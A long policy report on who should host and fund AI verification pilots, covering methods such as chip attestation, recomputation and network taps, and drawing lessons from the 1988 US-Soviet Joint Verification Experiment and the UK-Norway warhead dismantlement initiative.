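# Which institutions should host and fund AI verification pilots

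## What a verification pilot needs from its host and its funder

An AI verification pilot is a trial, on working hardware, of a method for checking another party's claim about its AI training or use without seeing that party's secrets. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a small one. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is fitting a rack of Nvidia H200 chips with devices that copy network traffic and a system for re-running samples of the rack's work. The firm wants to use such equipment to check, among other things, an operator's claim that a set of chips runs only inference and no training. Inference means using a finished model to answer requests. Training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves, and so produces a new and perhaps more capable model. An outsider has to check the operator's claim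 without seeing the weights or the customers' prompts.

Verification pilots matter because few companies or states will join a slowdown that nobody can check. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for a pause, and according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* they disagree about a good deal. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would like the companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved. Danny Sawyer of Google suspects that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because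 he prefers planning ahead to reacting in a panic. By September, Amodei was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. The July statement asks the US government, one of the likely rivals, to sponsor the international effort, and most of the trouble over hosts and funders stems from that conflict.

### How an outsider can check the rack

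The chip itself is one source of evidence. Confidential computing is a set of hardware features that keep data encrypted while the chip works on it. Attestation is a signed report from the chip on what hardware and software it is running. Together they could show an outsider that the rack has loaded an approved inference program and the expected model. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI of a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, lists three limitations. The outsider has to trust the chip's designer, its manufacturer and their handling of the secret keys. Protection against someone with physical access is weak, and current versions do not suit the largest models, whose weights fill several terabytes of memory.

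Recomputation needs less trust in the chip. The outsider picks random entries from the operator's log, re-runs them on separate trusted hardware and compares the outputs. The outputs do not always match even when the operator is honest, because chips add the same numbers in varying order, which changes the rounding. An operator could try to hide something within these normal differences, so a pilot has to measure how large they are.

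Neither method shows whether the log is complete. Network taps address this gap by copying the traffic on a data-centre cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a tap that computes a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change but from which nobody can recover the data. The outsider receives only the hashes. The operator stores the original data and must later feed a random selection into a closed facility, which checks it against the hashes. If the operator has falsified a share *p* of its records, *k* random checks catch at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. So 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of catching an operator who falsifies one record in a thousand, however much traffic the cable carries. The design's main limit is that the tap sits on the link between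 the data centre and the outside world, so it makes the results of secret training hard to smuggle out but does not directly stop the training.

"No training" is a negative claim, so it can't be observed directly. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes the usual workaround, compute accounting, in which the operator proves what all of its chips did and shows that this work used up their capacity. If a rack offers 1,000 chip-hours a day and an outsider can confirm that 980 of them went to inference, at most 20 remain for anything else. Wiping the machines' memory, and proving that it was wiped, helps close the remaining gap. Amodo's *Memory Wipes* puts a full wipe of one of Nvidia's GB200 systems at about 24 hours, or about 43 minutes if the disks are left out. A host that sells computing time will be reluctant to give up a day of it, and the only way to learn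 whether it will is to ask.

Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, recommends starting with an inference-only demonstration, but pilots should probably not stop there. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft of a full verification system for rival states, raises the objection that the distinction between training and inference is too coarse to catch covert AI development, and that a verifier needs evidence about individual workloads. An inference-only pilot could therefore succeed at checking a claim that no treaty would rely on. Amodo's engineers say they need companies and governments to tell them which claims matter most.

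### What works now and what does not

Two long reports from July 2025 assessed how far AI verification is from use. One of them, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), describes six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features in the chips, network taps, and analog sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work. States could set up the human layers fairly quickly, though nobody knows how well they would work against a government determined to cheat. Baker and colleagues judge that the technical layers will likely remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress.

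Baker and colleagues list what is missing. Nobody can yet verify from a cluster's recorded traffic that the cluster ran only the declared work. Engineers have to design or find suitable taps and sensors, and somebody has to build small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure. Recomputation needs tests that catch code and data designed to fool it. They suggest that money could come from AI security institutes (government bodies that test advanced models), philanthropists or the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and that pilots could come about through company commitments and work with the institutes. Companies, intelligence agencies or entrants in a public contest could then attack the results.

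*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, is more optimistic about what verification could eventually achieve, but not about what it can do now. It rates rules on data-centre computation as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort, given purpose-built monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides have checked. The paper bases this rating on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for instance that developers can spread training over many sites and that armies and intelligence agencies will be among the users.

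The agreement between the two reports is some evidence, but weaker than two independent findings would be. Both are analyses on paper, Miles Brundage is an author of both, and Baker and colleagues describe theirs as a working paper without formal peer review. Testing a rack in a real building would settle more. A pilot can also make do with less mature instruments if its host lets inspectors in. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often substitute for immature technology.

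### The jobs inside "organiser"

Organising a pilot involves at least six jobs, and who should do each is a separate question. The host provides the premises and the machines, and controls access to them. The funder pays for the pilot. A builder makes the monitoring equipment, and a red team tries to defeat it. Somebody keeps the test plan, deciding what claim is being tested, which attacks are allowed and what counts as a failure. Somebody also decides whether to publish the results.

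Giving two or three of these jobs to one body creates predictable problems. A builder that controls the test plan will tend, even if honest, to choose attacks it has already thought of. A host that operates the rack commercially and also controls publication may let concern for its customers influence what it publishes. A red team that relies on repeat orders from builders has a reason to go easy on them. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues) describes the same problem in model testing, where companies have an interest in favourable tests of their own products and outside testers may come to depend on those companies for repeat business.

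The test plan needs to be controlled by someone other than the builder, because false alarms can be hard to tell from cheating. A hash that fails to match may mean cheating, a flipped bit or a bug in the checking software, and the mismatch alone doesn't show which. The draft on mutually trusted chips calls for testing to find the typical false positives and their causes, and for an agreed procedure for attributing each anomaly to error or malice. If the builder classifies anomalies after they occur, it can dismiss any awkward result as a bug.

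Some projects already separate building from testing. Lucid Computing, a startup that builds verification equipment, operates a testbed in which a government-funded red team has technical authority over the test plan and publishes the results, including negative ones. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* presents this separation as one of the project's main contributions, more so than any particular component. The company has an interest in saying so, but the arrangement is still better than having a builder test its own equipment. Amodo's survey ranks adversarial testing among the least developed parts of AI verification.

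Complete separation is difficult because six bodies need contracts with one another, and the people who understand the equipment best are usually the people who built it. In almost any pilot, it still seems worth ensuring that the builder does not control the red team and that the funder cannot veto publication. If both conditions are met, a government that both hosts and funds the pilot does less damage.

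### Testing a model and checking a rival

The nearest literature on who should do such work concerns evaluations, which test what an AI model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Thurnherr and colleagues compare four arrangements: a government institute develops the tests alone, develops them with contractors, pays outsiders to develop them independently, or leaves them to the AI companies. They choose between these based on expertise, ability to handle classified information, speed, incentives to prevent the harm, access to the model and ability to bear the cost. Government institutes do well on independence and secrecy, and less well on cost.

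In *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) drew on nine regimes for checking firms in other industries. They recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to the model's internals. Private auditors under public oversight can handle governance audits and tests that use only the model's inputs and outputs. Stein and colleagues think these public bodies might need hundreds of employees in a large jurisdiction, as in nuclear safety.

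Much of this applies to verification pilots, including the questions about expertise, incentives and access, but the preference for a public body applies less well. When a government tests a company's model, both operate under the same legal system, the government can compel access, and it is independent because it is separate from the company. In a treaty between the United States and China, each government is itself a party with something to hide. Scher and Thiergart assume that those trying to defeat verification would be well-resourced state actors, a different kind of opponent from a firm that slightly misreports its records.

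Security clearances give an evaluator access to classified data on pathogens or cyberattacks, but requiring them at the host of a verification pilot may shut out the engineers whom the pilot has to convince. An evaluator can also keep its test questions secret, and often should, but a verification method has to work even after the rival has read its design, because each state will use it to check the other and will have the other's equipment in its buildings.

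### Assurance and exposure

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the ban needed on-site inspections. Khrushchev offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year still allowed underground tests. An article in War on the Rocks cites this episode to argue that the number of inspections is a political judgement about how much doubt a government will accept, because every inspection that gives assurance is also a chance to spy.

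The article argues that AI makes this old problem worse because its parts reinforce one another. To learn whether a training run stayed under a limit, a monitor may want to know how many chips a site has, how they connect, how busy they are and what they are running. Those same facts show how fast a country can mobilise computing power and how a leading company organises its most valuable process. Hiding some of them leaves doubt, which domestic opponents of the treaty can use to demand more inspection. Better analysis software catches more cheating but also extracts more information from the data the monitor has stored.

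Cryptographers can answer part of this. Lawfare explains that one party can run an agreed program on its private data and show the other only the result, with proof that the right program ran on the right data. That may be enough for a single question, but War on the Rocks argues that the answers to many questions may together reveal more. A long series of innocuous attestations may reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments, and outages may reveal how reliable a country's computing base is, especially if an analyst compares them with satellite images and hiring records. The author calls for "filterability", which means the inspected party should be able to verify what the monitor collected, kept and disclosed. The author concedes that it is conjecture whether anyone can achieve this against a hostile state.

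A pilot can replace some of the conjecture with measurement if its organisers plan to give the red team two assignments. In the first, the team plays the operator and tries to hide a training run. In the second, it plays the verifier, collects everything that legitimately leaves the building over several months, and sees what secrets it can reconstruct. The choice of host determines how much there is to find. A university cluster running public models has few secrets to lose, so its operators will readily agree to host, but a clean result there is weak evidence about a frontier company's data centre, or about one that also does military work.

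### Four criteria, and how to observe them

This report compares the candidate institutions on four criteria. Each needs to be tied to something observable, because it is otherwise too vague to settle disagreements.

*Technical depth* means that the institution's own staff can install, operate and break the equipment. Good evidence is a record of running current AI chips under load with monitoring attached, and of publishing a successful attack on a comparable system. A budget for consultants is weaker evidence, especially for the red team. States can rehearse their attacks in private on copies of the equipment, so surviving a mediocre red team is little evidence that a system would withstand a state's attack.

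*Perceived independence* is the belief, among people who did not choose the institution, that it would report a failure as readily as a success. Good character is hard to observe, so outsiders can instead check who the contracts allow to delay or edit the report, and whether the institution has ever published a finding that embarrassed the funder of the work.

*Classification constraints* are the legal limits on who may see the premises, the design and the results. The main things to find out are whether a person without a security clearance may stand next to the rack and which office must approve the report before it is released. Hosts may overstate the need for secrecy. Thurnherr and colleagues warn against this in biological risk testing, where much of the work needs no clearance. The tap design by Cankaya and colleagues is also public, in open conference proceedings.

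*International acceptability* is the willingness of a rival government to take part and to believe the outcome. The simplest test is whether the rival's engineers may enter the building. A harder test is whether they may bring their own instruments and leave with a piece of the equipment. The draft on mutually trusted chips proposes that both sides inspect the simple optical parts that control where data flow, and that these parts be easy to swap, so that an inspector can pick one without warning and take it to a laboratory. The host country has to permit this and the rival has to let its engineers travel, and choosing a neutral host does not guarantee either.

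The criteria conflict with one another, especially depth of experience and openness. The institutions with the longest practice in verification between hostile states include the laboratories that design nuclear weapons, which are among the hardest places in the world for a foreigner to enter.

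## Nuclear weapons laboratories: the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988

On 17 August 1988, Soviet weapons scientists measured the yield of an American nuclear explosion at the Nevada Test Site. On 14 September, an American team measured a Soviet explosion at the test site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. The two governments called this the Joint Verification Experiment. It is a close precedent for an AI verification pilot because each rival tested its preferred method on a real nuclear explosion and had to let the other near something it badly wanted to hide.

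### Seismometers or a cable in the ground

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. The United States and the Soviet Union promised to respect the limit, but neither ratified the treaty, and they disagreed about how to check it. The Soviet Union preferred seismology. An underground explosion sends waves through the Earth, and seismologists can estimate its yield from the size of the waves recorded thousands of kilometres away.

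The Reagan administration wanted to use CORRTEX, a method that requires the inspectors to be at the test site. They lower a coaxial cable into a hole near the bomb and send electrical pulses down the cable. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, so each pulse returns sooner than the last, and the timing shows how fast the shock wave travels. A larger explosion drives a faster shock wave. For a 150-kiloton test, the useful part of the record lasts about two thousandths of a second, and the inspectors need to know what kind of rock lies within about 50 metres.

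*Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods* (Lamb, 1988) compares the accuracy of seismology with that of CORRTEX, a hydrodynamic method. The US State Department put the uncertainty of seismology at a factor of two, so that 95% of estimates for a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. It expected a factor of 1.3 from CORRTEX at the Soviet site, or roughly 115 to 195 kilotons. But newer studies put the uncertainty of seismology at a factor of 1.5 or 1.6, and at 1.3 once the Soviet site was calibrated. Calibrated seismology would then be as accurate as CORRTEX and would not require foreign engineers at every large test.

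Lamb also doubted that anybody needed such precision. Even with an uncertainty of a factor of two, a 300-kiloton explosion has only one chance in 40 of appearing to be within the limit, and the chance that two such explosions would both appear to be within it is one in 1,600. The administration had not explained why it needed to reduce the uncertainty to a factor of 1.3, and Lamb wondered whether it had just picked the best figure it thought CORRTEX could reach. AI pilots could easily repeat this mistake by basing the certainty a treaty requires on what a favourite instrument can achieve.

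### Who hosted, who paid and what crossed the border

In April 1987, according to Lamb, the Soviet Union suggested experiments at both test sites, though the White House later described the experiment as an American initiative. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests* reported that the foreign ministers, George Shultz and Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted the principle in September 1987 but not the method, because Washington insisted on CORRTEX. They reached agreement in December. In January 1988, twenty testing experts from each country visited the other's site.

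The visit to Nevada began badly. Troy Wade, who had been the senior Department of Energy official for nuclear weapons, recalled that the head of the Soviet delegation told a press conference at Las Vegas airport, in effect, that his side did not trust the United States and did not believe anyone could make these measurements (Nevada Test Site Oral History Project, *Interview with Troy Wade*, 2007).

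Shultz and Shevardnadze signed the formal agreement, which was 105 pages long with its annex, at the Moscow summit at the end of May. Soviet technicians had already been working in Nevada for weeks. Charles McWilliam, who led the American side's dealings with them on site, explained in the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Charles McWilliam* (2007) that the engineers decided what would happen and when, and the negotiators in Geneva then put it in writing.

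Each country exploded its own bomb on its own territory, and the host country paid the expenses. The Nevada test cost $25 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*, within the $10 million to $60 million range that the Department of Energy spent on each ordinary test. About 45 Soviet staff worked at the Nevada site.

The host was supposed to pay, but the United States paid for drilling at the Soviet site. CORRTEX needed a straight, deep hole beside the one that held the bomb. The Soviet side warned that it could not drill one, the Americans told it to try, and the hole came out crooked. The United States then offered to do the drilling. Wade expected this to end the project, since it meant bringing an American crew and rig into a secret Soviet site, but the Soviet side agreed. The Department of Energy had to pay out of its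 own budget, and Wade put the cost at about $12 million.

The equipment travelled in C-5s, the US Air Force's largest transport aircraft. According to the *JVE Airlift Fact Sheet* (1988), one left Nevada on 15 April with about 12 passengers, stopped at Dover and Frankfurt, and landed at Semipalatinsk on 17 April. Lamb, following the chief US negotiator's testimony to Congress, counts seven aircraft in total, while Wade remembered five. The Los Angeles Times' *Air Force Jet Delivers Monitors to Soviet Site* quoted the Soviet news agency Tass as saying that one aircraft delivered 45 tons of monitoring equipment. The Soviet team brought its own seismic recorders to Nevada.

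AI pilots will probably face a problem like the crooked hole. A data centre may be willing to install a network tap but unable to fit it to the verifier's tolerances. The budget should include money for the verifier to do such work itself, and the host should agree in advance to allow this.

### What each side protected

The cable was the main technical danger because it could pick up the electromagnetic pulse from the exploding bomb, and a detailed analysis of that pulse would reveal facts about the bomb's design and performance. Lamb explains that American engineers had designed the CORRTEX recorder to avoid measuring the pulse, and that a host could also require shielding around foreign recorders. It was harder to convince the host that a foreign recorder really was so limited. According to McWilliam, the two sides did not settle the details of an "anti-intrusive device" during the experiment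 and were still negotiating over it in Moscow afterwards.

The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976 contained one solution. As Wade described it, the visitors would send two complete sets of measuring equipment. The host could take everything apart to inspect it, then choose which set the visitors would use. The United States spent a lot of money preparing for this, but nobody ever put it into practice. A similar procedure would suit a network tap.

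Americans could not enter the Soviet trailer camp in Nevada without an invitation, and signs near the fenced-off Soviet cables warned of deadly force. Each host could search the visitors' belongings. On 17 July Soviet inspectors found tools, wire and samples of soil and rock from the test site in crates belonging to one American official and two contractors. The State Department called the incident a misunderstanding and did not send the three men back. Both delegations included intelligence officers, and each side knew about the other's.

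The experiment revealed some information without anyone breaking a rule. American intelligence had known little about the quality of Soviet weapons scientists. After meeting Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team, Wade and his colleagues concluded that the Soviet scientists were better than they had thought and that the United States ought to worry more. An AI pilot will leak information in the same way, because engineers who spend several months beside a rival's engineers will learn how good they are, however well the cryptography works.

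### An awkward result

Press reports summarised by Lamb put the expected yield of the Nevada explosion, code-named Kearsarge, at about 140 kilotons. The US seismic network supported that figure, but the two American measurements made with CORRTEX cables gave slightly more than 150 and slightly more than 160 kilotons. Washington was promoting CORRTEX as the more accurate method, yet its results made an American test appear to breach the 150-kiloton limit. If the yield really was 140 kilotons, the seismic method, which Washington considered inadequate, gave the correct figure.

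Lamb calculated that if the yield was 140 kilotons and CORRTEX was as accurate in Nevada as the State Department claimed, two readings that high would occur about once in 300 trials. The bomb may have been bigger than expected. The Department of Energy reportedly decided to make a radiochemical estimate, which is based on the atoms an explosion leaves behind. One explosion is a small sample, and these figures reached the public through the press.

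The organisers had made it harder to tell which method was right. The Soviet Union had originally proposed that each side supply the bomb for the other's test site, which would have let the visitors check both methods against a yield they knew from their own design. Under the final agreement, each host used its own bomb. Without an independent figure, the two sides agreed to treat the reading from a cable in the bomb's own hole as the true yield, which made one of the two rival methods the standard for judging both.

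An AI pilot can avoid this problem cheaply. The red team can start a forbidden training run at a time only it knows, keep a sealed record, and later compare that record with the verifier's findings.

The American government had also announced the result it wanted. In a statement on 17 August, the White House said it hoped the experiment would give the Soviet Union the information it needed to accept routine American use of CORRTEX (Reagan Library, 1988). In a second statement on 14 September, the day of the Soviet explosion, it declared that the experiments had demonstrated the method's "effectiveness and nonintrusiveness" (Reagan Library, 1988), although nobody can have studied the Semipalatinsk data very closely by then.

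### From the experiment to the treaty

Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed new verification protocols on 1 June 1990, and the Senate received them on 28 June, according to a statement by the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee (1990). The protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty included both sides' methods. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017) lists seismic and cable measurements for tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, and on-site inspection for those above 35 kilotons. The treaty entered into force in 1990. Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of the two laboratories that designed American nuclear weapons, hosted Russian scientists under the treaty for a test in Nevada in March 1992.

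The experiment thus led to an agreement without showing which method was better. Its larger effect seems to have been to get each side used to having the other's engineers present. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, Mikhailov later considered the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists the experiment's main result. It's hard to say how much credit the experiment deserves, because participants tend to remember such projects fondly and relations between the two governments were improving anyway. Still, both sides had already carried out the inspections that the protocol required.

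Lamb feared that the attention CORRTEX received would make it a requirement in later treaties for which it was unsuitable. Engineers could not use it with confidence on explosions below several tens of kilotons, and it could not help verify a complete test ban, because inspectors needed advance notice and a cable within metres of the bomb. A successful inference-only pilot could do similar harm if governments came to treat its equipment as the standard for every AI agreement.

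### Why weapons laboratories could do it

Laboratory staff knew what they had to keep secret. Someone who has designed a bomb can judge whether a cable or a visitor's question would give anything away, and few other people could. McWilliam told the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project that perhaps 3,000 Americans understood some part of nuclear testing and fewer than 100 understood all of it. In talks after the experiment, officials from Washington accused laboratory staff of passing secrets to the Soviet side. McWilliam thought the officials could not follow the conversation well enough to tell what was secret. This is one side's account, from a man who called the officials "policy weenies", but the problem is real, because people who do not understand a secret tend either to protect everything or to miss important leaks.

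The laboratories also had staff with security clearances who could work beside a live weapon and a foreign delegation at the same time. The United States carried out six other underground tests while the Soviet technicians lived at the site.

American scientists' experience of testing also helped them assess possible cheating. They had used CORRTEX cables in about 100 tests, so they knew how an oddly shaped canister or a layer of gravel could distort a reading. The weapons laboratories checked which restrictions on canisters would keep the measurements valid without disrupting their own programme. But only a few of those tests had run the cable down a separate hole from the bomb, and Lamb could find no systematic review of the method's accuracy.

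The laboratories' main weakness was their lack of independence. Los Alamos staff had developed CORRTEX, as Siegfried Hecker, the laboratory's director at the time, told the Atomic Heritage Foundation. The laboratories also designed the weapons whose testing the treaty would restrict. This was a poor arrangement by the standards set out earlier for separating builder, host and red team, but Soviet experts compensated for it by measuring the same explosion with their own instruments. A pilot that includes a real adversary may tolerate a host with a conflict of interest, but a purely American pilot at an American weapons laboratory would lack that safeguard.

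### What carries over to AI

The laboratories' skills in physically inspecting equipment they do not trust should transfer well. An AI pilot needs a recorder that cannot capture more than the parties agreed, a way for the host to dismantle it for inspection, and evidence that nobody has altered it since. Engineers who have done this for a measuring cable beside a nuclear device could do it for a tap on a data-centre cable. They are also used to assuming that the adversary is a well-funded state, which many commercial security testers are not.

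The laboratories' most important advantage in 1988 was knowing the secrets that had to be protected, and that advantage would not carry over to AI data centres. The main secrets there are a company's model weights and training methods, and a bomb designer is no better than most outsiders at judging which patterns of network traffic would reveal them. In the policy memo *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, Kraprayoon (2025) writes that much of the critical expertise is in universities, startups and leading AI companies rather than traditional government laboratories. Kraprayoon has some reason to stress this, because the memo argues for funding arrangements that would bring in those groups, but the claim is plausible.

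The laboratories' experience with declared nuclear explosions gives them little help in finding an undeclared training run. A nuclear test was a single event that the host announced weeks ahead, whereas a data centre runs many jobs at once without notice, and the violation may be just one of them.

The weapons laboratories do have suitable machines. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE* describes dedicated AI testbeds at seven national laboratories, ranging from single processors to systems with hundreds of nodes. Los Alamos has Venado, a supercomputer with Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, and Livermore, the other weapons-design laboratory, has El Capitan, which uses AMD chips. The department has worked with chip designers for decades, and its staff already use the testbeds to attack AI models and to study ways of processing data without revealing them. The privacy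 research is probably the closest to verification.

Livermore's present work is far from a verification pilot, as its newest testbed shows. According to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), electric utilities and their suppliers can upload AI models to a platform called Mjölnir, which attacks the models to see whether they misbehave or expose private data. The owners of these models want to find the faults. A verification pilot would test a claim about everything a cluster has done, and the owner making that claim may be cheating. Although running Mjölnir gives Livermore practice in attacking models, it offers little preparation for dealing with an operator who falsifies its logs.

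### Getting in, and getting the results out

The 1988 experiment shows that a weapons establishment can admit a rival's engineers when two heads of government insist, but that hosting them takes a lot of work. McWilliam usually spent about 80 hours a week on site, and his staff looked after the visitors around the clock. The weekend trips, which included Disneyland and the beach, were partly meant to keep the visitors from looking for secrets. This workload was tolerable for 45 people and one explosion, but an AI pilot would need visitors to return over many months, sometimes without warning, to swap parts or draw random samples.

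A weapons laboratory could avoid some of the clearance problem by hosting a pilot on an open testbed. The Department of Energy runs its testbeds at several levels, from open science through controlled unclassified information to classified data, and some are available for open research. A pilot at the open level would need no classified material, but it would also lose much of the benefit of a cleared staff, and the laboratory would then offer little more than a good public computing centre.

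Classification also affects publication. A records schedule at the National Archives lists the Department of Energy's files on the Joint Verification Experiment as partly classified, even though the experiment was meant to convince a rival. In an AI pilot, a laboratory's red team might discover an attack that also works against American military equipment, which would give the government a strong reason to suppress the pilot's most useful finding. The contract should at least allow an outsider without a security clearance to announce that the verification method failed.

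### Would it look military?

Holding a civilian trial at Los Alamos could make AI verification look like part of weapons work. Chinese engineers might not want to explain the trip at home, and an American company might not want its customers to read about it. The Department of Energy calls its testbeds "a neutral platform", but a platform can be neutral between American agencies and chip vendors and still seem to Beijing to be on the American side.

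The Joint Verification Experiment is a weaker precedent than it looks for hosting AI verification pilots at nuclear weapons laboratories. It does show that rivals have accepted such hosts before, since the Soviet Union sent scientists to Nevada and the United States sent its own to Semipalatinsk. But a large nuclear explosion can only take place at a test site, so neither government had a civilian alternative, and the subject was already entirely military. An AI rack fits in an ordinary building, so a pilot could use a civilian site. The goodwill from the experiment also did not last. *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, recounts that American and Russian delegations celebrated the 25th anniversary together in Nevada in 2013, but that both governments let the 30th pass without comment five years later.

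Reciprocity is the part of the precedent most worth copying. Each side opened its own site in exchange for entry to the other's, and each could retaliate if the other behaved badly. Two AI pilots with the same rules, one in each country, would be easier to accept than a single pilot at an American laboratory. This only works if both states have a comparable site to open. Norway had no nuclear weapons site when it later worked with Britain's weapons laboratory in the UK-Norway Initiative.

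For a first pilot on a commercial claim, a weapons laboratory therefore looks more useful for supplying people than for hosting. Its engineers could attack the equipment and design the inspection procedure while the rack was kept at a site that is easier to enter. The case for hosting at a laboratory is stronger if the claim concerns a military or intelligence data centre. The trial would clearly not be civilian, the staff would need clearances anyway, and the secrets would again belong to the state.

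## A weapons laboratory working with a non-nuclear state: the UK-Norway Initiative

In 2007 the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which designs and maintains Britain's nuclear warheads, began working with Norway, which has no nuclear weapons. Through the project, called the UK-Norway Initiative, the two governments wanted to find out how Norwegian inspectors could confirm that Britain was dismantling a warhead without themselves learning how to build one. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) describe it as the first attempt by a nuclear-armed state and a non-nuclear one to do such research together.

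The UK-Norway Initiative is a closer precedent for some AI pilots than the 1988 experiment. Only a few countries have companies that build frontier models (the most capable ones), and many governments that would want assurance about those models have no comparable models to show in return.

### What Norway was not allowed to know

The Non-Proliferation Treaty limits both sides of such an inspection. Article I forbids the recognised nuclear powers to help a non-nuclear state make nuclear weapons, and Article II forbids non-nuclear states to seek or accept that help. Warhead design information would count as help, so both governments could be in breach if an inspector learned too much. The Norwegians therefore had their own duty to avoid learning it. The Soviet scientists in Nevada had no such duty and had a strong incentive to learn what they could.

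Britain has a closer partner for this kind of work in the United States. A 1958 agreement lets the two countries exchange classified information about nuclear weapons, so they can study the most sensitive questions in depth (U.S. Department of Energy 2017). In 2011 they rehearsed a monitored dismantlement at AWE's Burghfield plant, using a realistic mock-up with real fissile material inside (Plant 2019, *The Disarmament Laboratory*). Norway could not have attended, and its work with Britain had to use a version of the problem that contained no secrets. Britain and Norway began with a single warhead out of many because they thought that was the easiest task (Hoibraten 2011).

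### A bomb made of cobalt

AWE and the Ministry of Defence took part for Britain. Norway sent people from the Institute for Energy Technology, the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, the Norwegian Radiation Protection Authority and NORSAR, which does the country's seismic monitoring. VERTIC, a non-governmental organisation that specialises in verification, helped the two governments agree on terms and then stayed on as an independent observer.

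The first two exercises took place in Norway, with the countries' real roles reversed. Norway played "Torland", a nuclear power that had promised to dismantle its ten remaining "Odin" bombs, and British experts played inspectors from non-nuclear "Luvania". The Norwegians therefore had only invented secrets to guard, and the British had no reason to mention the real ones they knew. The mock bomb contained cobalt-60, a radioactive isotope that is dangerous if handled carelessly but reveals nothing about weapons. The planners based Torland's laboratory on generic elements that any weapons complex might contain.

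In December 2008 the inspectors toured the site and negotiated what they could do there. In June 2009 they returned and followed the bomb through several days of dismantling. They swept rooms for hidden radioactive material, sealed doors and containers, and checked containers with radiation detectors. To stop the hosts from swapping the seals, the inspectors stuck glitter to each one in clear adhesive, photographed the random pattern, and later took a second photograph to check that the pattern matched.

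The third exercise, in December 2010, moved to a low-security building on an AWE site. Britain now played the host and Norway the inspector. The planners told the British team to put security first and to volunteer nothing.

VERTIC's role is harder to judge. Its observer watched the joint planning team at work, and *Presentation on the UK–Norway Initiative on Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Verification* (Reistad, Burjan and colleagues, 2009), the partners' briefing to other treaty members, included a separate slot for him. Plant writes that VERTIC's role shrank after 2010 as the two governments got used to each other. VERTIC had helped set up the project, so it was not a complete outsider, and observing the planning gave it less power than control of the test plan would have. An AI pilot should give its observer at least a contractual right to publish.

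### The information barrier, and why both sides built it

The most instructive piece of equipment was an information barrier, a device that measures something secret and shows the inspector only whether it passed. A germanium detector picked up gamma rays from a sealed container. Each radioactive material emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, so an electronic unit could compare the energies with those of the declared material. The unit showed a green light if the material was there and a red light if it was absent or there was too little of it. It then deleted the readings.

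If the host builds such a device, the inspector may suspect a hidden switch that turns the light green, and if the inspector builds it, the host may suspect a hidden memory that keeps the readings. Looking at the light can't settle either worry, so Britain and Norway agreed on one design and built two prototypes from it, one at AWE and one in Norway. They used ordinary commercial components in modules that the host could swap at the inspector's request, so that the inspector could take the old module away and examine it.

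After a measurement, the inspector could examine every module except the one that had processed the data, since it might still hold secret information. One way around this is random selection before use, which the partners tried with seals in 2010. From a supply provided by the hosts, the Norwegians picked two sets of seals at random, took one away to test to destruction and had the other fitted to the container. Under the 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions, by contrast, the host would have made the choice.

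Suppose the host offers *n* identical units, and the inspectors choose one to use and take all the others apart. A host that has rigged one unit escapes detection only if the inspectors happen to choose it, a probability of 1/*n*, or one in ten with ten units. If the host has rigged two or more, the inspectors are certain to take at least one of them apart and catch it. This works only if the inspectors can recognise a rigged unit and nobody can swap the chosen one on its way to the room. In the 2010 trial, both sides lost sight of the seals at some point between selection and use.

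The software raised the same problem. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes two versions that did the same calculation. One used Ada, a fairly readable language that needs a separate program, a compiler, to turn it into machine instructions, and someone might have tampered with the compiler. The other used assembly code, which is much closer to machine instructions but more tedious to read. The partners wanted to learn which version a suspicious outsider would find easier to check.

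### What worked and what did not

At the end of the 2009 exercise, the British inspectors reported high confidence that the declared objects had gone through the declared process. The information barrier had worked all four times they used it.

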